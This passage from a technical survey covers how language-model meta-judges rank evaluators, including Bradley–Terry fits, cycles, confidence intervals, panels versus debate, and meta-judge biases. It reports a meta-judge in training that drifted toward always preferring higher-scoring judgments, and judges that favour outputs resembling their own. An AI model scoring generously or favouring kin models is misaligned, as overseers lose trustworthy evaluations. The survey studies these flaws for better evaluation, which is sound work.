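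The meta-judge itself got worse, preferring the higher-scoring judgment in 63.04% of comparisons in round 1 and 97.68% in round 2. This can't be a preference for better responses, because both judgments in a pair concern the same response. If the highest score always wins, the most generous of the 11 judgments becomes the example to imitate, and the model learns to score generously whatever it is judging. Its average score did rise, from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. It also began giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, though the rubric allows only whole points. These fractional scores preserve some distinctions between good responses, but with scores so close to the maximum, later improvements became difficult to detect.

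Pairs with equal scores are more revealing, because only the reasons can separate them. They made up roughly 40% of comparisons, judging by how the reported percentages combine. In these pairs, the judgment listed first won 47.79% of the time in round 1 and 87.75% in round 2. A pair with a consistent winner contributes one first-position win and one second-position win, so consistent pairs alone would give 50%. To reach 87.75%, at least three-quarters of the equal-score pairs must have gone to whichever judgment came first, both times. (This assumes that the figures cover both orders of every pair. The published percentages for unequal scores don't quite fit that assumption, so the estimate is rough.)

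Reading each pair in both orders kept position bias from favoring either judgment, but it could not show which judgment had better reasons. By round 2, the ranking mostly reflected which judgments had the higher scores, and there was little information for ordering the rest. The researchers say position bias hindered further improvement in round 3, and they trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

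### From ranking judgments to ranking evaluators

Each of those rankings concerned a single response, so the winner's score applies only to that response. Ranking evaluators requires scores that hold across many responses.

To rank evaluators, someone samples responses like those the evaluators will face in use, and every evaluator judges every response. For each response, the meta-judge compares the evaluators' judgments in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. Each evaluator's credits are added up across all responses, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives each evaluator one score. Ten evaluators form 45 pairs, so comparing their judgments of 200 responses in both orders takes 18,000 comparisons.

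Using one of the ten evaluators as a fixed baseline and comparing the other nine with it would take only 3,600 comparisons. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this shortcut for comparing responses rather than evaluators. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare the responses of 20 models and ranked the models 20 times, using each model as the baseline once. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings gave the same rank to 61% of the models.

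Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores gave a ranking somewhat closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, than comparing each model with the usual fixed baseline did. The rank correlations were 96.4% and 95.0%. Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament that needs fewer comparisons because each new model faces only opponents of about its own strength. On a leaderboard of 20, a new model needs around five opponents instead of 19, and the results were nearly the same. If meta-judges behave similarly, using a fixed baseline is a risky way to reduce the number of comparisons when ranking evaluators.

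A Bradley–Terry ranking of evaluators can be made without a meta-judge. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ranked 21 language models as judges by giving them pairs of conversations in which one conversation had a single planted flaw. A judge had to name the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. The ranking treats each judgment as a match between the judge and the conversation pair, which the judge wins only if all three answers are right. The judges' scores ranged from 762 to 1,959 Elo points, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first.

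This design replaces the meta-judge's opinion with a known answer, which makes the wins much more trustworthy. But two judges that both identify the flaw get the same credit, even if one explains it far better. The design also requires responses whose flaws someone has planted or already found, whereas a meta-judge can compare judgments of any response.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

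Any ranking assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A meta-judge can violate this without making an obvious mistake in any single comparison. Suppose three evaluators differ in soundness, coverage and usefulness as follows:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness of the reasons | A | B | C |
| Coverage of the faults | B | C | A |
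| Usefulness to the reader | C | A | B |

If the meta-judge picks whichever evaluator is better on two of the three qualities, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no ranking can represent. If each wins 70% of its comparisons against the next, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. More data won't help, because the model has too few parameters. With ten evaluators, it has to describe 45 win rates using nine score differences.

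Studies of how often language models produce such cycles have had them compare responses, not judgments. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo gave non-transitive verdicts on 4.0% of instructions when the three models being compared were far apart in quality and 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, did so on 21% to 23%, regardless of the gap in quality. Position bias accounted for only part of this, since GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on instructions where none of its verdicts depended on the order of the responses. Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced position bias but made cycles more common.

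Xu and colleagues found no full cycles among the 20 models after averaging over all instructions and both orders. Cycles on individual instructions were uncommon, and the consistent verdicts outweighed them. Averaging may well remove cycles among evaluators too, when those cycles are mostly noise. It wouldn't remove the cycle in the table above, because the evaluators' strengths there are the same on every response.

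Ties cause a second kind of contradiction, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) counted both kinds when models compared responses, and found that most came from ties. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 7.2% of groups of four responses contained at least one contradiction, compared with 11.7% for GPT-4o and 32.4% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

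Many of those ties were artificial. In the usual method, the judge reads each pair in both orders, and a changed winner counts as a tie. This ignores how confident the judge was each time. Wang, Song and colleagues instead add up the probabilities the judge assigns to each verdict across the two orders. Suppose the judge gives X a 60% chance of winning when X comes first and 40% when X comes second, while Y gets 30% and 50%, and a tie gets 10% each time. The totals are 1.0 for X, 0.8 for Y and 0.2 for a tie, so X wins, whereas the usual method would record a tie. This change reduced the violations to 1.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and 2.8% for GPT-4o.

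Part of that improvement is automatic, since a method that declares fewer ties has fewer ties to contradict. Accuracy against the human-checked labels also rose, by 1.2 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 6.9 for Llama-3.2-3B. This is partly automatic too, because a tie counts as an error whenever the label is not a tie. The idea should still work for meta-judges, since the split pairs in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* are the same kind of tie, and the probabilities might have shown a preference in some of them.

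It is easy to check a set of results for cycles before fitting anything. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a method from the early study of paired comparisons. In any group of three without a cycle, exactly one member beats both others. An evaluator that beats s others is that member in s(s − 1)/2 groups, so:

number of cycles = number of groups of three − sum of s(s − 1)/2

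Suppose five evaluators beat 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 of the others. In 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8 of the ten groups of three, one evaluator beats both of the others, so the remaining two groups are cycles. Five evaluators can have at most five cycles, so the coefficient of consistency is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, where 1 means no cycles. This is only slightly above the 0.5 that coin tosses would average with five evaluators. The coefficient is much more informative with many evaluators, because coin tosses then average close to zero.

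A ranking without cycles can still be arbitrary. A meta-judge that followed a new random order in each run would score a perfect 1, but its rankings would differ from run to run. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also compare the rankings from repeated runs. They had three small models prioritize people for housing support or emergency care. Llama-3-8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen2.5-7B produced the most stable rankings on all four, despite having the most cycles on three of them. Neither check detects a consistent bias, so a meta-judge that always chose the longer judgment would get a perfect score on both.

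### How certain a ranking is

Suppose one evaluator beats another on 55% of 200 responses. The 95% interval for that win rate is about 48% to 62%. This corresponds to an Elo lead between −14 and 85 points, so the true lead could easily be zero.

For a full ranking, the usual method is the bootstrap, which draws 200 responses at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, refits the scores, and does this many times. The middle 95% of an evaluator's scores form its interval. The bootstrap should redraw whole responses rather than individual comparisons. If only one of ten evaluators notices the fault in a response, it may win nine comparisons at once, and treating these as nine independent results would make the interval too narrow. Tang and colleagues make a similar correction in *RankJudge* by grouping results on the same conversation pair.

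Their ranking barely changed when computed from a random 10% of the results, with a rank correlation above 0.95. But it changed noticeably when a different model wrote the test. GPT-5.5, which wrote and checked the original conversations, ranked second as a judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third, while the other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order. Resampling could not have revealed this, because the same model wrote every conversation pair in the original test. A meta-judge's own preferences pose the same problem in a ranking of evaluators, because they affect every response and so aren't reflected in the intervals.

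The top of a ranking can be more fragile than the rest. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing the most influential 0.003% of Chatbot Arena's votes was enough to change the first-placed model. Rankings from human votes and from language-model judges were about equally fragile. This is a worst case, since exactly those votes would not be lost by chance, but it's a good reason to report two evaluators with nearly equal scores as tied.

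Even when a ranking has the right order, the gaps between scores may be wrong. Kargi and Salinas had eight language models judge responses by 55 models, and compared the resulting Elo scores with scores from human votes. The order was mostly right, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98. But the scores were off by 46 points on average, with strong models consistently scoring too high and weak models too low.

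Kargi and Salinas blame the practice of recording every verdict as a win, a loss or a tie, which treats a narrow preference like an overwhelming one. Their judges graded each response from 1 to 10 on six criteria. The judges agreed with people only 53% of the time when the average grades were close, but 85% of the time when they differed by more than four points. Kargi and Salinas therefore replaced each win with a probability based on the difference in grades. For the judge DeepSeek-V3.2, a one-point difference counts as a 59% chance that the higher-graded response is better, and a six-point difference counts as a 90% chance. This reduced the average error across the eight judges from 45.9 to 17.9 points and barely changed the order.

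Applying this to evaluators would require a meta-judge that grades both judgments or provides its probabilities, because a bare "A" or "B" doesn't show how large the difference is. Converting grades into probabilities would also require some human comparisons of judgments. The idea that this would help as much with judgments as it did with responses is an inference.

Human comparisons can also produce intervals that allow for the judge's systematic errors. Kargi and Salinas do this with conformal prediction. They take models scored by both the judge and humans, measure how far the judge's scores are from the human ones, and make the interval for a new model wide enough to cover about 90% of those errors. With ordinary wins and losses, the typical interval was 132 to 261 Elo points wide, depending on the judge. With probabilities, it was 74 to 143 points wide, which is still too wide to separate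 models of similar strength.

The guarantee also holds only if the new model resembles the earlier ones. A 90% interval of this kind for an evaluator would require at least nine other evaluators that people had already ranked by comparing the evaluators' judgments, and probably many more for the interval to be narrow enough to use.

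## Panels and debates between models

A ranking made by one meta-judge reflects that model's preferences, and resampling the responses won't reveal those preferences. Using several models can help if their quirks cancel out. How well this works depends on how often the models make the same mistakes, and on whether they vote separately or confer first. Most of the evidence comes from panels that judged ordinary responses or answered exam questions, so applying it to meta-judges is an inference. The exception is a 2025 project in which a panel scored judgments.

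### Votes, averages, discussion and referral

Suppose three meta-judges must choose between judgments A and B from the rice example. In the simplest arrangement, each reads the pair without seeing the others' verdicts, and the majority verdict is final. If each chooses correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. With nine such meta-judges, the majority would be right 90% of the time.

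Averaging the models' probabilities takes their confidence into account, which a majority vote does not. Suppose three models give judgment A a 90%, 45% and 45% chance of being better than judgment B. B wins the vote two to one, but A wins on the average, which is 60%. Weights can reduce the influence of a model that did badly on earlier items. If the first model has a weight of 0.1 and the other two have 0.45 each, the average falls to 49.5% and B narrowly wins.

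In a discussion, the models read one another's reasons and may change their minds. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, use this procedure to judge responses:

1. Each model gives a verdict, a confidence score and its reasons, without seeing the others' output.
2. If all the verdicts agree, the process stops.
3. Otherwise, the models take turns in random order. Each reads everything written so far and updates its verdict. This continues for up to three rounds, or until the verdicts agree or stop changing.
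4. If the models still disagree, a stronger model reads the whole record and decides.

On 1,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, this procedure matched the human verdict 60.2% of the time, compared with 59.7% for the best single model, a difference of five pairs. The experiment did not include a plain vote for comparison, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which settled disagreements, was stronger than the panel's members, so even a larger gain would not have shown that the discussion helped.

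Other systems give the models different roles. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026), advocates defend the competing answers before a judge and sometimes a jury. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), a study of bias in panels, pairs a judge with a critic whose prompt encourages it to disagree.

A person can also do the last step. People then review only the cases where the models disagree, but nobody checks the cases where the models agree on the wrong answer.

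### ScaleEval

ScaleEval, which Chern and colleagues built in 2024, uses this kind of referral. Its models are long out of date, but it shows how debate can replace most of the human labelling in a meta-evaluation.

Three models (GPT-4-Turbo, Claude-2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo) receive a question, two responses and a criterion such as helpfulness. Each explains its reasoning in under 150 words and either picks the better response or judges that neither is better. In the next round, each model receives the others' verdicts and reasons, comments on them, and keeps or changes its own verdict. If the three still disagree after a fixed number of rounds, a person reads their arguments and decides.

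The outcome becomes the gold label for that pair of responses. The researchers then mark an evaluator by its agreement rate with these labels.

ScaleEval therefore assesses evaluators only indirectly. The marks depend on their verdicts alone, and the debaters never compare their reasons.

Chern and colleagues first tested the debates against the judgments of seven Carnegie Mellon students with relevant knowledge, who served as the human experts. Groups of three students compared responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude Instant and Gemini Pro, making 30 comparisons in each of four scenarios, for a stated total of 120. The table shows how often each source of judgments agreed with the experts, averaged over the three pairings of those models.

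| Scenario and criterion | Debate | GPT-4-Turbo alone | Claude-2 alone | GPT-3.5-Turbo alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming, helpfulness | 66.7% | 58.9% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| Coding, interpretability | 80.0% | 67.8% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Math, reasoning | 83.3% | 67.8% | 41.1% | 38.9% |
| Writing, creativity | 73.3% | 65.6% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| All four | 75.8% | 65.0% | 45.8% | 45.6% |

The debate did better than GPT-4-Turbo alone in 11 of the 12 combinations of scenario and pairing, and it favored the same model as the experts in all 12. The individual rates are imprecise, though. Each is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests it is based on 30 judgments, and even the highest, 26 out of 30, has a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 95%.

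It's also unclear what produced the ten-point gain over GPT-4-Turbo. Chern and colleagues didn't compare the debate with a vote on the three models' first verdicts, and their results don't show how many labels came from the person who settled deadlocks, where human help is probably most useful.

They then used the debate results to score four evaluators on 14 combinations of scenario and criterion. On average, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the debate results 78.0% of the time, GPT-3.5-Turbo 62.9%, Auto-J (an open model trained as an evaluator) 61.9%, and Claude-2 60.7%. Agreement varied widely between combinations. On the helpfulness of answers to math questions, GPT-4-Turbo agreed 82.5% of the time and Auto-J 35%. For coding questions, GPT-4-Turbo came last on the same criterion with 60%, and Claude-2 led with 72.5%. Smaller gaps mean little, because a single prompt changes a rate by 2.5 points.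 Auto-J's lead over GPT-4-Turbo on questions of judgment, 75% to 72.5%, is a difference of one prompt.

Three of these four evaluators were also the debaters, so the gold labels partly reflect their own judgments. This seems to have raised their agreement with the labels. Both experiments covered the same four combinations of scenario and criterion for responses by GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude Instant, though not exactly the same prompts. On these, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the experts 65% of the time and with the debate 76% of the time. The corresponding figures were 44% and 56% for Claude-2, and 38% and 56% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Comparison with an evaluator that didn't debate would show whether the debaters have an unfair advantage, but the only one, Auto-J, wasn't compared with the experts.

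In a last experiment, Chern and colleagues garbled the criteria, for example by masking some letters. With masked letters, GPT-4-Turbo's average agreement with the debate fell from 77% to 63%, and Claude-2's fell from 56% to 22%. Claude-2 refused to answer about half the questions with masked or gibberish criteria, on the grounds that it had too little information. Declining to apply an unreadable criterion is arguably the better behavior, though Chern and colleagues treat it as a weakness.

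### A panel that scores judgments

*Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel of models as meta-judges, which read a judgment and decide whether to trust it. They score each judgment separately, so the method isn't pairwise, and judgments A and B from the rice example could both pass or both fail.

People first drafted a simple rubric, and GPT-4 expanded it and assigned the weights. It has seven criteria, each scored from 1 to 5:

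| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the judgment | 0.20 |
| Logical soundness | 0.20 |
| Completeness | 0.15 |
| Relevance to the context | 0.15 |
| Fairness | 0.10 |
| Clarity of the explanation | 0.10 |
| Impact | 0.10 |

The pipeline keeps a judgment only if its final score is above 4.5. Suppose one meta-judge gives a judgment 4 for completeness and impact and 5 for everything else, for a weighted score of 4.75. Another gives the same marks except for a 4 on both accuracy and soundness, for a weighted score of 4.35. The average is 4.55, so averaging keeps the judgment. Voting discards it, because more than half of the meta-judges must score it above 4.5 and only one of the two does.

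The test used JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, each with one objectively correct response. GPT-4o-mini judged 350 pairs and picked the correct response in 216. Li and colleagues measured precision, the share of kept judgments that were correct. Their abstract describes three agents, but the panel results below come from two, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Method of selection | Precision |
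|---|---|
| Keep everything | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini checks its own judgments with a short prompt | 68.9% |
| Best single meta-judge with the long rubric (Claude) | 70.2% |
| Panel discussion | 72.6% |
| Average of two meta-judges | 75.6% |
| Vote of two meta-judges | 77.3% |

Voting improved precision by 15.6 points over the raw judgments and by 8.4 points over GPT-4o-mini's check of its own work. But a method can raise its precision by being stricter about which judgments it keeps. With two meta-judges, voting keeps a judgment only if both score it above 4.5, in which case their average is also above 4.5. Given the same scores, voting therefore never keeps a judgment that averaging would discard. Some of voting's lead may come from keeping fewer judgments, and a fairer test would adjust the thresholds until both methods kept the same number.

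The percentages also limit how many judgments voting can have kept. For example, 85.7% precision on coding means that six of every seven kept judgments were correct. Only 25 of the 42 original coding judgments were correct, so voting kept at most 24 correct judgments and at most 28 of the 42 overall. The same reasoning for all four subjects shows that voting kept at most 234 of the 350 judgments and discarded at least 116, or about a third. The 19-point gain over the baseline on coding may be based on as few as seven judgments.

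The strength of the meta-judge mattered more when the original judge was weak. The small model Llama-3.1-8B wrote judgments that were correct 50.3% of the time. With the same model as meta-judge, selecting among these judgments raised accuracy only to 51.8%, but with GPT-4o it rose to 67.8%.

Much of the rubric concerns reasons, but the gold label covers only the verdict, so the experiment does not show whether a panel can recognize sound judgments.

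### Does debate beat a vote at equal cost?

In Li and colleagues' experiment, discussion cost twice as much as voting and did worse. Adding a third participant or giving participants roles such as expert and critic lowered precision slightly. Adding a model to summarize the discussion lowered precision from 72.6% to 65.4%, below what GPT-4o-mini achieved alone. Li and colleagues suspect that the meta-judges' opinions converged during discussion, removing the diversity that makes a vote useful.

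Many favorable reports on debate compare it with a single judge. For example, *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey, reports that the early debating system ChatEval correlated with human judgments 10% to 16% better than a single model did. But a debate among three models over three rounds produces nine outputs, and nine independent verdicts would also beat one. The useful comparison is between a debate and a vote with the same number of outputs.

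*Debate or Vote* (2025) found that when models answer questions, majority voting accounts for most of the gains credited to debate. On its benchmarks, voting alone raised the average accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B from 72.1% to 76.9%. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on three sets of questions, but had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange.

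Debate does sometimes beat voting when both use the same number of model calls. In *MADIAVE* (2025), models inferred product attributes that a listing implied but did not state. With ten calls each, debate reached 87.9% accuracy and voting 86.7%. Average accuracy can also hide debate's effects on individual items. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting only slightly on reasoning tasks, because it corrected many wrong answers but also made many correct ones wrong.

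The evidence most favorable to debate in judging comes from *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared debates of up to ten rounds among seven copies of a model with a single vote among seven copies. Debate did better in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, did worse in six and tied in one. On LLMBar, where judges choose the response that follows an instruction better, debate gained between 1.0 and 4.1 points with all four models. On JudgeBench, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 2.1.

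These gains required many more judgments. Hu and colleagues developed a rule that stops the debates once the judges' accuracy stabilizes, but on JudgeBench that still took five or six rounds, or 35 to 42 judgments per item instead of seven. They also prove that debate beats a vote on the first verdicts, assuming that at least one debater starts with the right understanding of the task and that the debaters' responses are independent given how each understands it. Responses from copies of one model may well not be independent in this way.

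*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that debate lowered accuracy in every configuration it tested. Small models marked answers as correct or incorrect with the reference answer in view, and three of them debated for up to five rounds. They may have had little to discuss because they could already see the reference answer. Voting barely helped. The best trio of models beat the best single judge, which was right 89.55% of the time, by 0.06 points, a difference within the margin of error even with 64,824 judgments.

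Hu and colleagues' data suggest why results vary so much. At the start, some of the seven judges were right and others wrong. By the third round, usually either all seven were right or none were. Discussion can spread a persuasive mistake as easily as a correct argument. It also makes agreement less informative, because seven judges that have influenced one another no longer provide seven independent opinions.

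Debate probably helps more when one participant knows something that the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a judge endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often when a critic could challenge the model that proposed the answer. This worked only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment compared debate with one-sided argument, not with a vote, so it doesn't show that debate is the best use of a strong critic. People may benefit more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, but voting produced the largest gains when several judges took part.

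Collecting independent verdicts and voting is the sensible default for comparing judgments. Only Li and colleagues' small experiment supports this directly, but equal-cost studies of question answering mostly support it indirectly.

### Shared errors limit voting too

Voting works only as far as the voters make different mistakes. Kohli expresses this as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

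Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine votes if r is 0 and as one if r is 1. Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39 when they judged how one sentence relates to another, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

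The panel was right on 72.0% of these items, and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli also had the models compare 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark with known answers. There the effective number of votes was 2.0, and the panel's accuracy was 92.7%. The best single judge reached 95.5%, though in practice identifying that judge requires labelled data. Weighting each judge by its measured accuracy left the panel at 92.7%. Asking the models to reason step by step on the sentence task made their errors more alike.

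Panels can still beat their best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt gave only as much information as about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat each combination. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller gap between the within-family and cross-family correlations, and each of the three most similar pairs of judges in that study combined models from different companies. Choosing models from several companies is sensible, but the correlation between their errors still needs measuring.

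Shared errors also make it less effective to refer only disagreements to a person. Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 sentence items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, about 29 items. If a person had reviewed the other 681 items and always answered correctly, total accuracy would have been about 97%, but that person would have had to review two-thirds of the set. A looser rule, such as referring only votes of five to four, would save work but miss more errors. ScaleEval has the same weakness, because nobody reviews a label once its three debaters agree. If a person also checked a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, that would at least show roughly how many are wrong.

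### Weighting judges without labels

Weighted voting usually requires labelled items to show which judges deserve more weight. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimate this from the comparisons alone. Their method, BT-sigma, extends the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge k a number σ(k):

P(judge k prefers m to n) = 1 / (1 + e^−((s(m) − s(n)) / σ(k)))

Each item has the same score s for every judge. If m leads n by one unit, a judge with σ = 0.5 should prefer m with 88% probability, and a judge with σ = 2 with only 62%. The computer searches for the scores and σ values that together best fit all the judges' probabilities.

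The fitted σ gives some information about a judge's reliability because consistent preferences are easy to fit. If a judge clearly prefers m to n, n to q and m to q, one set of scores can explain all three preferences, and a small σ fits well. If its preferences form a cycle, the best fit is close to 50% for every pair, which means a large σ.

An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives every judge equal influence, so the result is the same as averaging the judges' probabilities before fitting. In BT-sigma, a judge's influence on the scores is proportional to 1/σ, so inconsistent judges count for less. Before fitting, Qian, Sun and colleagues average each judge's probabilities over both orders of each pair to remove position bias.

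They tested the method with eight small open models that compared summaries of news articles. The table shows how closely the resulting rankings matched human scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Average of each summary's win probabilities | 0.452 |
| Bradley–Terry with wins and losses | 0.473 |
| Bradley–Terry with probabilities | 0.494 |
| BT-sigma | 0.505 |
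| Best single judge (Gemma-2-9B), Bradley–Terry with probabilities | 0.504 |

Most of the improvement over simple averaging came from fitting Bradley–Terry scores, and estimating the judges' reliability added about 0.01. The full panel of eight did no better than its best judge, but BT-sigma has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know in advance which judge is best. Judges with smaller σ tended to agree more with people (the correlation between 1/σ and performance was 0.72), although with eight judges this is a rough estimate.

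Using BT-sigma for meta-judging would mean replacing the summaries with judgments of the same response, and the judges with meta-judges. The models would have to provide probabilities. Qian, Sun and colleagues take these from the model's internal output, which restricts their version to open models.

Consistency is also only a proxy for correctness. BT-sigma may rate a meta-judge that always strongly prefers the longer judgment as one of the most reliable on the panel. A consistent minority can gain influence over a noisy majority, but if most of the panel favors length, the final ranking will too. Qian, Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limit. No method of this kind can determine whether the majority is biased or correct without some labelled comparisons.

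## Biases of the meta-judge

A meta-judge is biased when its choice depends on something other than which judgment is better, such as which one comes first. Using a panel doesn't remove a preference that most of its members share, so such preferences still need to be measured. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that its meta-judge tended to favor judgments that came first, were longer or gave a higher score. Nearly all the other figures below come from models that judged ordinary responses rather than other judgments, so applying them to meta-judges is an inference.

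### Position

The direction of position bias can depend on the prompt's layout. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of similar length for each of 200 news articles. When the models had to name a winner, reversing the order of the summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the layout. The models usually favored the summary next to the article, which was the first one if the article came before the summaries and the second if it came after. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. If meta-judges behave similarly, moving the response from above the judgments to below them could reverse the bias.

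Zarei and colleagues suggest that models choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better. Their evidence is indirect, because the pairs whose winner changed were barely more alike in wording or structure than the others. But the idea fits the results in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, where the preference for the first judgment was much stronger when both judgments gave the same score.

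In the PRIMEAPE dataset, twelve models from 2024 and 2025 compared pairs of responses in both orders. Mikhailov and colleagues found that the models reached the same verdict in both orders 64.8% of the time on average. The models chose whichever response came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%, and in the remaining 16% they switched between a winner and a tie. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same verdict in both orders 87% of the time, and the small Qwen2.5-7B only 31%.

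Newer models show much less position bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five language models of 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they hardly ever changed their verdicts when the order of the two responses was swapped. However, one response in each pair was known to be better. Two judgments by capable evaluators may be much closer in quality, so a current meta-judge still needs to be checked for position bias.

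The usual correction for order bias is to combine the verdicts from both orders, which often leaves a tie. To get more stable verdicts, Zarei and colleagues let the models answer "equal" and had them analyze both summaries before choosing. When the models judged one criterion at a time, these two changes together reduced the share of order-dependent outcomes by 44% to 65%. But the models named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and in more than half they answered "equal" in both orders. That leaves few verdicts to base a ranking on, and without human labels it's unclear whether the ties were right. When the question was about overall quality, adding only the "equal" option made the outcomes less consistent in six of eight settings.

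### Length

A longer critique can point out more real faults, so a meta-judge is often right to prefer it. The preference becomes a bias when the extra text adds nothing.

People also prefer longer responses, so Mikhailov and colleagues compared the models with human annotators on the same pairs. The models chose the longer response 64.9% of the time and the annotators 60.2%. When judging overall quality, the models and annotators chose the longer response at almost the same rate if the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but if one response was at least twice as long as the other, the models chose it 9.1 percentage points more often. Longer responses also differ in content, so this comparison doesn't isolate length. Padding one text without changing its content isolates length better.

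One way to correct for length bias is to make the texts equally long. Zarei and colleagues used a program that counted the words in each summary and sent it back for revision until it was within 10% of a target length. Among pairs with a winner, the longer summary won 74% before this change and 57% after it. The average difference in length was by then only about one word, so most of the longer summaries' remaining advantage probably had some other cause.

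Requiring evaluators to write critiques within a word limit could hurt an evaluator that has found four faults more than one that has found a single fault. Shortening finished critiques could remove real findings. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* instead discarded pairs whose winner was too long, which protects the training data but doesn't make the meta-judge less biased.

### High scores

A meta-judge that can see the scores in two judgments can use them as a shortcut. By the second round of training in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the meta-judge almost always chose the judgment with the higher score. It's less clear why it would favor higher scores.

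An irrelevant score can affect a model's verdict. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt included a note that called the text a revision and gave an earlier score, which was actually a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. Because the note also called the text a revision, the earlier score may not account for the whole drop.

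In another test, GPT-4.1 reclassified 222 messages that an older model had labelled incorrectly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it couldn't see the old label and 11.3% when a similar note included the label. Following an earlier verdict differs from preferring the higher of two scores, but in both cases the model relies on a previous evaluation instead of the text.

One can measure a meta-judge's preference for higher scores by raising the score given in a losing judgment, leaving its reasons unchanged, and counting how often that judgment now wins.

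Hiding the scores stops the meta-judge from using them as a shortcut, but also stops it from noticing when a score doesn't fit the reasons given for it. Telling the model to ignore a score does not reliably work. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier score, the drop on one test summary was 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63. On a different set of 219 messages, the warning did prevent the average loss of accuracy. A reasonable compromise is to run each comparison with and without scores, and have a person review the pairs where the meta-judge's choice changes.

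### The meta-judge's own model family

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favor its own output, and it can extend to related models. A GPT meta-judge might therefore favor judgments written by a GPT evaluator.

Labels that attribute a text to the judge or to another model can bias the verdict in either direction, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Even without labels, a judge may favor related models because they often produce answers similar to its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The link remained after controlling for accuracy and was not limited to models of the same family.

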